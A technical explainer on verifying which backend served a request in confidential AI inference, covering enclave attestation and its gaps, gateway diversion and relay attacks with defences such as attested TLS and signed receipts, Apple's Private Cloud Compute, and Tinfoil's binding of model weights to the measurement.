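# Verifying which backend served an AI request when the model runs in an attested enclave

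## What an attested enclave proves, and which parts of the serving path it leaves out

Confidential AI inference means running a trained AI model inside hardware that keeps out even the company operating it, and giving users signed evidence of the software inside. In an ordinary AI service, the provider's servers decrypt every request. Anyone with enough access to those servers can read the prompt, copy it, or pass the work to a cheaper model, and the user has only the provider's word that nobody does. Intel, AMD and Nvidia now sell processors that let outsiders verify part of what users would otherwise have to take on trust.

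The evidence describes a machine and the program loaded on it, but a user wants to know whether that machine handled their request and produced the answer they received. The rest of the serving path, between the user's device and the backend (the machine and model server that compute the answer), includes gateways, load balancers, filters and billing systems, often on ordinary servers. Any of these can send a request somewhere else, and the evidence would still be genuine.

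### From loaded code to signed evidence

An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment or TEE, is a hardware-isolated environment whose memory the machine's owner cannot read or alter. For AI models the usual form is the confidential VM, an enclave the size of a whole virtual machine with its own operating system. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Isolation alone does little for a user at the far end of a network, who cannot see which program sits behind it. For that the hardware issues an attestation, a signed statement of which code it loaded. The exchange usually goes like this:

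1. The operator, meaning whoever runs the service and controls its machines, starts the confidential VM from an image, a file holding the software it will run.
2. Before the VM's operating system starts, the processor computes a cryptographic hash of what it has loaded, a short fingerprint that changes if a single byte changes. This hash is the measurement.
3. The program inside creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key in the enclave's memory and gives out the public one.
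4. The client, meaning the user's software, sends a fresh random number.
5. The program hands that number and a hash of its public key to the hardware, which signs them together with the measurement.
6. The client follows the signature up a chain of certificates to the chip maker, confirms that its own random number is there, and compares the measurement with a value it already knows.

*C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026), a design for clusters of confidential machines, lists what the measurement covers: firmware, kernel, the initial file system and the ordinary programs on top. The bytes in step 5 are supplied by the program, and on AMD's chips the firmware signs them without interpreting them (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, 2026). The signature therefore shows that this program presented this key, but somebody has to have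 read the program to know whether it made the key properly and kept the private half to itself.

Step 6 is only as good as the value the client already knows. Accepting only measurements on a list drawn up in advance is a form of pinning, and its reliability depends on who drew up the list. If the operator publishes a hash, a match shows only that the machine runs whatever program the operator hashed. A reproducible build provides stronger evidence because anyone can read the published source code, build exactly the measured program from it, and check that the hash matches. Biderman, Narayan and Ré, in *Mind the Trust Gap*, built a prototype for private chat at Stanford whose client checked a measurement. However, the machine came from Microsoft's Azure cloud and its VM code was closed source, so outsiders could not rebuild it, and they told readers that the demonstration required trust in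 Azure.

An operator who publishes source code can still serve one user a different program from everyone else. A transparency log guards against this by keeping a public, append-only record that lets anyone check which software or machines were approved, and when. The client accepts a measurement only if it comes with a proof that the log contains it. A further proof shows that today's log extends yesterday's with nothing removed, so two honest readers cannot end up with conflicting histories. Bad code can still get into the log, but only publicly, where researchers can inspect it. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes the underlying limit that "attestation proves code identity, not benignity".

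*Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT) Architecture* (Ritz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), defines the evidence as a report of the machine's state when the hardware collected it, which implies nothing about its state at any later time. An attacker who breaks into the running program an hour later does not change the launch measurement.

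### Why the processor and the GPU both need protection

Language models do most of their computing on graphics processors (GPUs), so a confidential VM on the main processor alone would leave most of the work unprotected. Protecting only the GPU also fails. Biderman and colleagues explain that the GPU runs small programs launched by a process on the main processor, and that this process handles the prompt in plain text, splits it into the units the model reads, and loads the model's weights (the numbers learned in training). An operator who can read that process can therefore get the prompt and the weights without breaking into the GPU.

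*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that Nvidia's confidential mode requires a host processor with its own enclave. At start-up, Nvidia's driver inside the VM and the GPU establish a shared secret, from which they derive the keys that protect data passing between them. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) traces that exchange and identifies the component that appears to produce the GPU's own attestation report. A careful client therefore checks two attestation reports, one from the processor covering the VM and one from the GPU showing that it is genuine and in confidential mode.

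The protection reduces throughput. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports a loss of 1 to 3% with careful configuration and 30 to 40% with stock software. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports a loss of 13 to 27% on Nvidia's B300. The results differ largely because of software settings, and all four researchers work for companies in the confidential-computing business, so they have an interest in low numbers. Even a small loss gives an operator short of capacity a standing reason to serve some requests on unprotected machines.

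Even together, the two documents don't cover all of the infrastructure. Yin and Wang found that on the B300, the host still launches the VMs, assigns GPUs to them and runs the switched network that joins the GPUs. A customer can verify that the GPUs are in confidential mode and that the network looks healthy from inside, but cannot yet tie the network's control software or routing tables to any attestation.

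### The path of one request

A lawyer pastes a contract into a research app and asks which clauses are risky. The app sends the request over TLS, the encryption protocol behind https. In an ordinary cluster, as Asad and colleagues describe it, an outer load balancer decrypts the connection (TLS termination) and forwards the request to a routing layer, which spreads the work across the available copies of the application. An AI service adds its own stages. The order of the stages varies between providers, and one program may handle several of them.

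| Stage | What it does | What an untrusted version could do |
|---|---|---|
| TLS termination | Decrypts the connection | Read or rewrite everything, or pass it to another service |
| Login and billing | Identifies the customer, counts usage | Link the contract to a name, single out one customer, inflate the count |
| Gateway | Chooses the backend or outside provider | Substitute a cheaper model, or fall back to one after a failure |
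| Load balancer | Chooses one machine from a pool | Steer a chosen user to a chosen machine |
| System prompt | Adds the provider's standing instructions | Change the instructions, for instance to favour short answers |
| Input filter | Blocks or redacts forbidden material | Delete a clause, or copy the contract to a moderation service |
| Tokenizer | Turns text into the numbered units the model reads | Cut off the end of a long contract |
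| Model server | Runs the weights and produces the answer | Load smaller or compressed weights, or return a stored answer |
| Output filter | Checks the answer before release | Remove a warning or rewrite a sentence |
| Logging | Records the exchange for debugging or billing | Keep the text in spite of a promise not to |

A provider can put only the tokenizer and the model server in an enclave and publish a valid attestation for them, but this doesn't change the other eight rows of the table.

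Among these, the gateway offers the most opportunity for abuse. Xie and colleagues studied the kind that coding tools use to reach several model providers through one address, which they call a router. It logs the customer in, picks one of the operator's accounts with a provider, attaches that account's credential, forwards the request, relays the answer and records the usage. By design, it handles the whole exchange in plain text. In a test described in *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026), an ordinary gateway exposed all three markers planted in the traffic, one each in the prompt, the answer and the provider credential. Altering the traffic is more dangerous than reading it. When the answer contains a command for a coding tool to run, one altered command is enough to take over the developer's machine. The gateway can also be set to alter commands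 only after a certain keyword or request count comes up, so an auditor who sends a few test requests would see nothing wrong.

### Six questions

"Is the model running in an enclave?" turns out to be a bundle of questions, and different evidence answers each of them.

1. Which code ran? The measurement answers this, provided somebody has matched it to source code and read the source.
2. Which weights did it use? Weights are large files that a server often loads from storage after launch. The measurement covers them only if the measured program checks their hash as it loads them.
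3. Did this request reach that code? Nothing in an attestation mentions the request.
4. Did anything alter the request first? It may arrive with a changed system prompt or a missing page.
5. Did this answer come from that code, unaltered? A component on the way back can edit or replace it.
6. Which physical machine was it? An attestation chains to a chip maker, and Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, observes that existing attestation cannot prove which organization manages the machine. That matters because people with physical access to a machine can break some enclaves.

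*VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) describes the same gap on small embedded devices, where attestation certifies the installed software but doesn't guarantee what the device computes afterwards. The paper lists the ways to pass off a false result, none of which plain attestation rules out: an attacker can invent the output without running anything, run the right program on a different device, run it with a different model, or stop it partway or swap in other code.

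### A gateway that diverts 30% of requests

Suppose a provider advertises a large model in an enclave and puts an ordinary gateway in front of it. Out of 1,000 requests, the gateway sends 700 to the enclave and 300 to an unprotected server running a smaller, cheaper model. Clients fetch attestations from a separate web address, so the gateway can distinguish attestation queries from model requests. It forwards every attestation query to the enclave.

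A client can make 100 attestation checks and have them all succeed while 300 of its prompts go to a machine it knows nothing about. The signatures are real, the measurement matches, and the enclave is running exactly the code it should, but the checks don't show that the prompts went to that enclave.

Passing 100 attestation checks doesn't limit how many requests could be diverted, because the gateway handles attestation queries and requests differently. Zero failures in 100 independent trials puts the failure rate below about 3% with 95% confidence, but only for attestation queries. Here the gateway diverts about 30% of requests, and even ten thousand checks would not reveal it. If the client could instead inspect the backends of real requests picked at random after the fact, the probability that ten inspections would all find genuine backends would be about 0.7 to the tenth power, or 2.8%.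 For 100 inspections, it would be around 3 in 10^16. The client therefore needs a check attached to the request, and a handful of such checks would be enough.

In the Stanford prototype, attesting the processor and GPU added two to six seconds at the start of each chat. This delay gives client software a good reason to check once and then stop, which also helps the gateway.

The same trick can be used to spy on users as well as to save money. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an endpoint-substitution relay, in which the client connects to a machine the attacker can read, and that machine relays the request to the real service and returns the real answer. Comparing outputs would not reveal the relay, because the advertised model produced the answer, but the attacker can read both the request and the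 answer.

### What each added check rules out

A client that checks only the signature and the measurement is open to an even simpler attack, in which the operator saves one attestation and hands out copies after switching the enclave off. The fresh random number prevents this. IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, the standard framework for remote attestation, treats such freshness as the defence against replay. The client then knows that some genuine enclave signed just now, but not where that enclave is. Sardar (2026), in slides for an IETF meeting in July, diagrams an attack that exploits this gap: the attacker forwards the client's number to a genuine machine and forwards the evidence back. The gateway in the example already does this, so 300 diversions still go undetected.

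Channel binding, the first defense against forwarded attestations, ties an attestation to the encryption key of the connection in use, so that it is valid only for that connection. The enclave handles its own end of the TLS connection, and the hash signed in step 5 is the hash of the key it uses there. This combination is called attested TLS. BlindLlama's *Attested TLS* documents a private AI service that applied the idea with an older kind of security module. The client compares the certificate on its connection with the hash in the signed evidence and disconnects if they differ. Without that comparison, the client would accept an authentic attestation forwarded by a malicious server.

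If the gateway now decrypts the connection itself, it must present its own key, which is not in the attestation. If it passes the connection through without decrypting it, every request inside goes to the enclave. The gateway can still connect some users to the cheap server, but a client that fails closed will send nothing once the check fails. The 300 silent diversions then become failed connections that somebody can count.

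This holds only if the bound connection ends inside the enclave, and the first component in the table above ends it earlier. *Bridging Remote Attestation with Secure Channel Protocol Proxies* (Ritz, Mihalcea and colleagues, 2026) explains that a proxy that terminates TLS holds two separate connections, so any binding to the client's connection stops at the proxy. The paper proposes letting the proxy help set up the connection, after which the client and enclave switch to new keys that the proxy cannot derive. The proxy then forwards bytes it cannot read. The proposal requires a cooperative proxy and is an early draft.

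Gu and colleagues compare designs in which the attestation endorses a long-lived key with designs that tie it to the key material of one session. An attacker who steals the long-lived key can impersonate the endpoint on ordinary hardware while the key remains valid, fetching fresh evidence for it as needed. With a per-session binding, key material stolen from one session can't be used in the next.

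Attested TLS is still unsettled. In *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) analysed protocols that replace the usual server certificate with attestation. They found that an attacker can redirect a connection to any server that runs the same software in an enclave, so one compromised machine would endanger every client. In their draft, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues report relay attacks on seven ways of binding evidence during the opening handshake, assuming the enclave's connection key can leak, and urge developers to attest after the handshake instead. The IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)* working group is chartered to write a standard for attestation bound to a TLS connection, but in September 2026 the IETF still listed the candidate protocols as drafts. For now, a provider that says it uses attested TLS also needs to specify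 which binding and which key it uses.

A service can also keep TLS termination at the edge, where login and load balancing happen, if the client encrypts the request body a second time, to the public key in the attestation. The gateway can decrypt the outer layer and see who is calling, but only an enclave with the matching private key can read the contract inside. This also works for a pool of machines. In the scheme Asad and colleagues describe, the client encrypts the body once under a fresh key and wraps that key separately for each enclave in the pool, which adds about 64 bytes per enclave, or 6.4 kilobytes for a hundred. The load balancer can still send the request to any enclave in the pool, but if it sends the request to the cheap server instead, that server cannot decrypt the body.

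The cheap model can no longer give the 300 requests a real answer, but the gateway may still be able to fake one, because anyone can encrypt a message to a public key. The gateway could discard the lawyer's request and submit its own, or return an answer generated without the contract. Either would work if the client cannot tell what produced the reply.

To deal with that, the enclave hashes the request it received and the answer it produced, then signs the two hashes together with a key that is held inside the enclave and covered by its attestation. This signed record of one request is called a receipt. Kiri and colleagues use a stricter version called proof of execution, in which the signed token covers the verifier's challenge, the program, its input and its output, and exists only if the program ran to completion. The client in the example sent 1,000 requests and holds 700 valid receipts,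 so it can tell that 300 answers came from somewhere else.

The request hash also detects changes made to the request on its way to the enclave, but the client has to know exactly which bytes to hash. If the research app's own server adds instructions to the lawyer's question before encrypting it, the hash will match what that server sent, and the lawyer won't learn what was added. If a filter rewrites the answer after the enclave has signed it, the signature no longer matches, and the client cannot tell an honest redaction from tampering. Moving the added instructions and the filter into the measured code solves both problems, but it gives reviewers more code to read.

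### An attested program that only forwards

Suppose the operator responds by writing a small new program that creates a key pair, decrypts requests, and sends the plaintext over the network to the cheap server. The program then signs whatever comes back, along with the hash of the request. The operator loads this program into a genuine confidential VM.

Every check passes. The processor hashes the program correctly and signs the client's random number. The connection ends inside the enclave, with the attested key. Nobody outside can decrypt the body, and each receipt carries the correct hashes of the request and the answer. The client gets 1,000 valid receipts for 1,000 requests, even though no enclave computed any of the answers. Requiring a GPU attestation too would raise the operator's costs but change little, because the program can leave a confidential GPU unused.

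Here the cryptography establishes that the request reached the measured program and that the program issued the answer. Only the source code shows whether the program also computed it. Whether the client rejects the forwarding program therefore depends on the value in step 6. A client that pinned the measurement of a reproducible build that reviewers have read will refuse the forwarding program because its hash doesn't match, but a client that accepts whatever measurement the operator publishes will accept it.

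Forwarding can be legitimate. An attested gateway is a useful product that forwards requests openly, and it can show that nobody in the middle read or changed the traffic it carried. It cannot show what the model provider does with a request, and Xie and colleagues, who built such a gateway, assume that the provider is honest. For the evidence to cover the backend, the forwarding code has to check the next machine's attestation, bind it to the connection it is about to use, and refuse to send if the check fails. The client then has to find that logic in the measured source. Both requirements apply at every further hop until the request reaches the machine that runs the model.

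## Apple Private Cloud Compute: the device decides which machines can read a request

The gateway in the example above could divert 300 requests because it chose the backend and the client accepted its choice. Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) takes most of that choice away from the gateway. PCC handles requests from Apple Intelligence, the AI features on iPhones, iPads and Macs, that are too demanding for the model on the device. Before sending a request, the device collects attestations from particular machines, checks them, and encrypts the request so that only those machines can read it.

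Apple's 2024 announcement, *Private Cloud Compute*, describes the backend, which Apple calls a node, as a server that uses Apple's own chips and runs a stripped-down operating system related to iOS. Apple locks down the whole server instead of one confidential VM on it. The node has no remote shell or debugger that would let an administrator in, and it runs only code that Apple has signed. A separate security processor (confusingly named the Secure Enclave) holds the decryption keys so that nobody can copy them off the machine.

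### From the device to a node

Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, set out the request flow from Apple's PCC Security Guide, then reverse-engineered the software on Macs and iPhones to see whether it follows the guide. Together with Apple's announcement, their account gives this sequence:

1. The device proves to Apple's Identity Service that it may use PCC and receives a long-lived credential, the Token Granting Token.
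2. Through a relay that another company runs, the device trades on this credential for a batch of one-time tokens, each meant to authorize one request.
3. When a request comes up, the device asks PCC's load balancer for machines. The balancer returns a subset of the nodes, those most likely to be free.
4. The device checks each node's certificate, which Apple issued when it installed the machine, and each node's attestation. It rejects any node whose measurement does not match a release in Apple's public transparency log.
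5. The device encrypts the prompt, the choice of model and the settings, and wraps the key separately for each node that passed.
6. It sends the package through the relay. A one-time token and a little routing information travel on the outside, and the Token Granting Token travels inside with the prompt.
7. PCC's gateway checks the one-time token. A node opens the request, checks the other token, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data.

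Dittmar and colleagues traced steps 4 to 6 to a background program on the device and confirmed that it validates the attestations. If the device cannot validate a node's certificate, it sends nothing to that node.

Apple does not rely on a load balancer that terminates TLS, because one can expose requests even when nobody acts maliciously. An engineer who turns on detailed logging to diagnose a fault may record thousands of requests in plain text. Apple wants guarantees that technology enforces, so outsiders must be able to analyse every component that a guarantee depends on, and nobody can predict what staff will switch on in a load balancer during an outage. PCC therefore keeps its load balancers and gateways but gives them no key to the request. IronCore Labs, a security vendor, describes the result as double encryption, with TLS around a package already encrypted to the chosen node. This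 is the second layer of encryption described earlier, except that Apple also controls the client and can make every device use it.

The load balancer still chooses which nodes to offer the device, so it can favour some and never offer others. It can also delay or drop a request, but it cannot make the device accept a node that fails its checks. If an attacker broke into a genuine node with a valid certificate and measurement, however, the device would accept that node, and a load balancer under the attacker's control could offer it to one chosen person every time.

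### Why the load balancer must not know whose request it is

Apple calls its defence non-targetability. An attacker who has compromised a few nodes should be unable to steer a particular user's requests to them, and would have to attack the whole system, which somebody is likely to notice. The load balancer cannot single out a user's requests if it receives nothing that identifies the user.

Both kinds of token use blind signatures, which let Apple sign a token without seeing it. In the textbook version, the device turns a random token into a number *m*, picks a second random number *r*, and sends Apple *m·r^e* mod *N*, where *N* and *e* are Apple's public key. Apple raises this to its private exponent *d*, which gives *m^d·r* because *r^(ed)* equals *r* mod *N*, and returns the result. The device divides out *r* and is left with *m^d*, a valid signature on a number Apple never received.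 When the token comes back later, Apple can verify the signature but cannot match the token to the account that asked for it.

The relay uses Oblivious HTTP, a protocol that hides the sender's network address from the service that reads the message. The relay receives the address but cannot read the message. According to the essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, Fastly and Cloudflare run the relays for Apple.

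| Component | Run by | What it receives | What the design keeps from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity Service | Apple | Account and device | Every request |
| Relay | Fastly, Cloudflare | Network address | The prompt |
| Gateway and load balancer | Apple | One-time token, routing information | Account, network address, prompt |
| Node | Apple | Prompt and both tokens | Account, network address |

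This separation fails if a relay company colludes with Apple, since together they could identify a user and route that user to a compromised node. IronCore Labs notes that even without collusion, Apple could target a region, though not a person. A dishonest service could also give each client a different Oblivious HTTP key and later recognize clients by the key they use. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* reports that Trail of Bits, a security firm, found this weakness in Meta's comparable service for WhatsApp, and that Apple prevents it by publishing its keys in the transparency log.

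Trail of Bits' *PCC*, a review written within days of the 2024 announcement and before Apple had released any code, points out that Apple can remove personal details from the routing information, but no one can remove them from the prompt itself. The lawyer's contract still names the client, and the node has to read it.

Suppose the fleet has 10,000 nodes, each request is encrypted to ten of them, and an attacker controls one. If the load balancer picks nodes evenly, the compromised node could decrypt 0.1% of all requests. For a person who makes 1,000 requests, the chance that it could decrypt at least one is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%, so heavy users should expect some exposure over time. However, the attacker cannot choose whose requests the node can decrypt, and most will come from people the attacker isn't targeting.

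An attacker who also controls the balancer can put the compromised node on everyone's list. Apple says the balancer's selections can be audited statistically, so a node that turns up too often would stand out. Trail of Bits objected that such an attacker could fake the statistics unless the auditing happens at the network level. The objection is strongest if the figures come from Apple's own servers. A device, by contrast, receives the lists directly, and the attacker has to put the node on them to read anything. With the numbers above, any given node would appear an average of 0.1 times over 100 requests from one device, so five appearances would already look odd. However, real balancers favor free machines, which makes the normal pattern harder to establish, and somebody still has to collect the lists and check them.

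Dittmar and colleagues tampered with the credentials and found that the checks were looser than Apple had documented. When they mixed tokens from two Macs, PCC accepted every combination, although according to Apple's documentation the service verified that the one-time token was derived from the long-lived one. A one-time token worked between two and five times. The node also accepted a Token Granting Token after the researchers had overwritten its signature with zeros.

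Those gaps mostly concern abuse of the service, and an attacker would still need valid one-time tokens. Another finding concerns privacy. Each one-time token contains a hash of the long-lived token combined with a random salt, so anyone who has both tokens and the salt can tell which requests came from the same device. Apple gives all three only to the node that processes the request. A compromised node could therefore link the requests it processes, but it could not learn from the tokens who sent them. Dittmar and colleagues told a conference in June 2026 that, after the researchers reported their findings, Apple clarified its documentation but did not change the protocol or the checks.

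### The software log and the limits on logging

Step 4 depends on the transparency log. Apple committed in 2024 to log the measurements of all code running on PCC, and to publish the matching software images within 90 days or when the relevant software updates come out, whichever is sooner. A device needs only the log entry to accept a release, not the published image, so a release can handle requests before outsiders can inspect it. However, Apple cannot later remove the entry without detection.

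Apple gives researchers more ways to inspect a release than most AI services do. Its *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* introduced a Virtual Research Environment, which boots the node software in a virtual machine on an ordinary Mac. Researchers can use its tools to check the log's consistency, download each release, run test models on it and modify the software. Apple also published source code for some components, including the on-device program that checks attestations. It offers up to $1 million for a remote attack that runs code on a node with any permissions the attacker chooses.

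Apple does not offer a reproducible build. The log identifies binaries, and Dittmar and colleagues point out that these come without symbols, the names that indicate what each function does. Researchers can confirm that a published binary matches the log, but not that it was built from the published source code. In the case of the zeroed signature, for example, Apple's source contains the missing check, but the live service apparently did not have it switched on.

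Logging was the last stage in the earlier table of the serving path, and the one where an ordinary provider can only promise. PCC nodes have no general-purpose logging mechanism. A filter program, whose source Apple has published, lets log entries and metrics leave the machine only if Apple has defined and reviewed their types in advance. Any data written to disk becomes unreadable at the next reboot, when the node discards the disk's encryption key. Trail of Bits approved of the idea but wanted the list of permitted fields, because a structured log can leak as much as a free-form one if it includes the wrong field. The firm also noted that, with so little information, Apple's own engineers may not see when the model starts to perform worse on real requests.

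A 2026 flaw made it possible to bypass part of this design. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), an entry in the public register of software vulnerabilities, an attacker with a privileged position in the network could leak sensitive information, and Apple fixed the problem in release 5E290.3. Cyber Security News reports that the flaw was in the first ordinary program to start on a node, and that an attacker could use it to write files with full administrator rights while the machine booted and to redirect measurements of the model's work to an outside server.

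SoftwareSeni's *Private Cloud Compute and the Trust Infrastructure Behind Apple's OS 27*, a company blog post and so a weaker source, explains that attestation missed the problem because it covers the installed software but not the writable configuration files that this program handles. If that is right, a node with altered settings would have presented the same valid evidence as a clean one. The same post reports that the problem was found using the Virtual Research Environment, so the research program worked as intended in this case. Apple paid the finder $150,000.

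### When the first machine needs a second

PCC now does more than it did in Apple's 2024 description, in which a device sends a prompt and a node answers it. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes in companies' published documents, recorded an expanded front page for the Security Guide in July. The contents it copied include an agent that runs on "proxy nodes" and calls tools on other nodes, another agent that holds a conversation over a lasting connection, and services for images and speech.

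Such a request can pass through several machines, and the device may have checked only the first. The solution, which the guide calls transitive trust, is for a node to validate the attestations of further nodes on behalf of the user's device. This is a production example of the attested forwarder from the end of the previous section, but here reviewers have to find the checking code in the published binary.

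Each hop adds another component that the device must trust. The device cannot redo a proxy node's check of the next machine, so an attacker who takes over the proxy can skip that check and send the plain text anywhere the network allows. A mistake in the checking code would affect every request that needs a second machine. ConductAtlas's copy also describes the conversational agent as keeping "bounded cross-request state". This appears looser than the 2024 promise that a node would keep nothing after returning the response.

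### PCC on Google's machines

In June 2026 Apple moved part of PCC onto hardware it had not designed. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that the most demanding tasks, such as complex reasoning and tool use, would run in Google Cloud on Nvidia GPUs. The new Apple models that handle these tasks draw on technology from Google's Gemini. The machines use Intel processors with TDX, Nvidia GPUs in confidential mode, and Google's Titan security chip.

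Apple does not consider those enclaves sufficient protection. In an ordinary confidential VM, the customer ignores the host system and relies on the processor to keep it out. Apple instead holds that it must publish all the software, from the firmware through the host's operating system to the application, and lock administrators out of it. This partly addresses the problem Yin and Wang described, in which the host controls much of the GPU machinery but does not appear in any attestation. Apple does not say in the announcement whether this software includes the control software for the network between GPUs.

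Three further measures deal with particular attacks:

- **A ledger of machines.** Apple keeps an append-only, cryptographically verifiable record of all the Google Cloud hardware in the PCC fleet. An attestation from a genuine Intel chip in somebody's garage would otherwise look much like one from Google's data center, and physical access is what attackers need to break such chips.
- **Two roots of trust.** For any component that could leak user data if compromised, the software attestation must rest on at least two independent vendors' hardware. An attacker who extracts one vendor's signing key can then forge only half of the evidence.
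- **A separate VM for keys.** The attested keys sit in a dedicated confidential VM that takes no outside input. The programs that read incoming requests are the likeliest to have exploitable bugs, and an attacker who gets into one of them does not find the keys in the same VM.

Apple said PCC on Google Cloud would ramp up towards the full set of these protections during the summer preview, but gave no timetable for individual measures. Someone using the preview in July could not tell from the announcement which protections already applied.

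Apple promised more detail at a conference that month, and an updated Security Guide and research program later in the year, with access to live nodes in a research mode. The guide's contents, as ConductAtlas recorded them in July, have no entry that names Google Cloud, TDX or the ledger. In November, Husain and Nguyen (2026) judged in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* that the move adds independent hardware roots but also lengthens the list of vendors, firmware and supply chains that users must trust. Both points seem right, because a forger now has to defeat more than one company's hardware, but a bug at any of several companies could expose a request.

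### What users still take on trust

On Apple's own chips, most of the evidence depends on Apple. Trail of Bits wrote in 2024 that attestation gives users only limited guarantees because Apple in effect owns the attestation keys. Apple also certifies the nodes, approves the software and writes the program on the phone that checks the evidence. If Apple certified a key that it kept on an ordinary server, a device could not independently detect this. In the Google Cloud version, the hardware evidence comes from several companies, but devices still accept only software that Apple has approved.

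Apple relies mainly on a controlled installation process to secure the hardware. Apple photographs each server's components before sealing it, checks the server again on arrival, and has an outside observer monitor the work. It also commissioned an audit of that process in the form of a SOC 3 report, a standard public assurance report on a company's internal controls. Ernst & Young concluded in June 2026 that the controls had been effective from May 2025 to April 2026. The controls include five checks on every node, a quorum drawn from three Apple teams to issue certificates, and a control to confirm that the offline signing hardware has issued no certificates outside the official procedure. This last control is directly relevant to the risk that an ordinary server could hold a certified key.

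The audit covers only provisioning. Ernst & Young gave no opinion on the performance or integrity of Apple's AI services, and did not examine users' devices or the physical security that three data-center companies provide for Apple. The audited period ended before Apple announced the move to Google Cloud. Users also have to trust the auditor's opinion, whereas their devices can check a measurement themselves on every request.

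Even a perfect attestation does not show what the approved program does with the data. Husain and Nguyen built a small demonstration based on Apple Reference Image, a feature that sends a raw photograph to PCC to certify that it came from a real camera. They wrote two server programs, put both measurements in a simulated transparency log, and had a client accept any program with a valid attestation and a log entry. Both programs passed and returned identical image files for 27 photographs. One also kept about 48 kilobytes of gradient, the numbers a training program uses to adjust a model, which the researchers used to reconstruct the 64-by-64-pixel version of the photograph almost perfectly.

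The experiment ran on two local servers, and Husain and Nguyen state that it is not evidence that Apple trains on photographs. The outcome also follows from the set-up, since the researchers approved the bad program themselves. In the real system, the bad program would be in a public log, where somebody could reverse-engineer it. But they would have to work from a binary without symbols, and the device would keep accepting the program in the meantime.

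Users cannot check the model's identity from its answers either. Apple says that model files on a node have the same integrity protection as code. Dittmar and colleagues sent PCC more than 40,000 requests. They repeated some of them between December 2025 and March 2026 and got the same results, which suggests that Apple had not changed the model. The model scored below Apple's published results on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, when given five worked examples first, as in Apple's 2024 testing. The researchers thought configuration differences were the most likely cause, but they could not rule out that Apple serves a slightly different model from the one it tested.

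Dittmar and colleagues found that the device chooses between its own model and PCC in the background without telling the user, and has no setting to keep every request local. On macOS 15.4, proofreading ran on the Mac, while summarizing went to PCC. PCC's protection does not cover requests that Apple's features pass to ChatGPT, according to the audit report. After a request has run, the user can consult the Apple Intelligence Report, which the Security Guide lists as the transparency data available on the device.

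The device encrypts each request to particular nodes, which limits which machines could have opened it first. This protects the phone's user well, but it is weaker evidence for anyone else, such as a law firm that has to show a client where a contract went, because Apple's announcements don't describe a receipt, signed by the node, that covers the request and the answer. In June 2026 a developer asked on Apple's forum, under the title *Private Cloud Compute trust model across multiple cloud vendors*, what attestation would let developers and users learn where a given request was processed, and whether they could pin requests to a region. The device must already have part of the answer, because Apple's chips and Intel's produce different evidence, and the software that checks it has to distinguish an Apple node from one in Google Cloud before encrypting a request.

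## Tinfoil and the Trusted Model Environment: tying an answer to particular model weights

Apple keeps the weights of its server models private, so Dittmar and colleagues could use only test scores to judge whether PCC ran the model Apple had described. A service that runs openly published models can offer better evidence. Anyone can download the same weights, hash them, and compare the result with the hash that the service's attestation covers. Tinfoil, a company that sells access to open models running in enclaves, has built its service around this comparison.

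### Why the measurement misses the weights

The processor measures what it loads at start-up, but the weights are loaded later. A model server such as vLLM, the open-source one Tinfoil uses, runs whatever model files it finds in a folder. Those files can take up hundreds of gigabytes, so they usually sit on a separate disk, which the operator's host machine supplies. Two machines with the same measurement could therefore run different weights, one using the full model and the other a cheaper, compressed copy.

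Tinfoil (2026) describes how a provider could degrade a model. The provider might quietly serve a quantized version, whose weights take less memory because they are stored less precisely, or reduce how much text the model can take in when traffic is heavy. An honest provider can also degrade a model by misconfiguring it. Users already report very different test scores for the same model from different providers, and usually can't tell why.

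Tinfoil checks the weights on every read because the host controls the disk. Checking a signature once after download would be simpler, but the host could supply the genuine files for that check and different ones when the model server reads them later. Putting the weights inside the measured image would also prevent this, but every model would then need its own enormous image, even though most of the software is the same across models.

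### From a published model to the measurement

Tinfoil's open-source tool for this is called Modelwrap. It connects the weights to the measurement in four steps:

1. Modelwrap downloads one exact version of a model from Hugging Face, the site where most developers publish open models, and packs the files into a read-only disk image. The layout is fixed, so anyone who repeats the process gets the same bytes.
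2. It divides the image into blocks of 4,096 bytes and computes a 32-byte hash of each. It packs these hashes into new blocks, 128 at a time, hashes those, and repeats until one root hash is left. This structure is a Merkle tree.
3. Tinfoil writes the root hash into a public configuration file, which also fixes the versions of the operating system and the model server.
4. The hash of the configuration file goes into the kernel command line, a line of settings that the operating system receives as it starts. The processor's measurement covers that line.

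Changing a single weight changes the root hash, which changes the configuration file and therefore the measurement. At start-up the enclave checks that the configuration file on its disk matches the hash in the command line. It then opens the weights through dm-verity, a Linux feature that Android's *Implement dm-verity* describes as a defence against malware that hides in a phone's system files. Whenever vLLM reads a block, dm-verity hashes it, follows the tree up to the root, and returns a read error if any hash doesn't match. A 140-gigabyte model has about 34 million blocks but only four levels of hashes above them.

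The disk also holds a header describing the tree, and a malicious host could tamper with that too. Tinfoil's code documentation, *Modelwrap* (2026), explains that the enclave ignores the header and works out the data size and other settings from attested values.

The tree stores one 32-byte hash for every 4,096 bytes, which adds about 0.8% to the size of the image. Loading a model from a fast disk takes about 80% longer with the checks, but a server usually loads its model only once. After that the weights are in GPU memory, so dm-verity doesn't affect speed.

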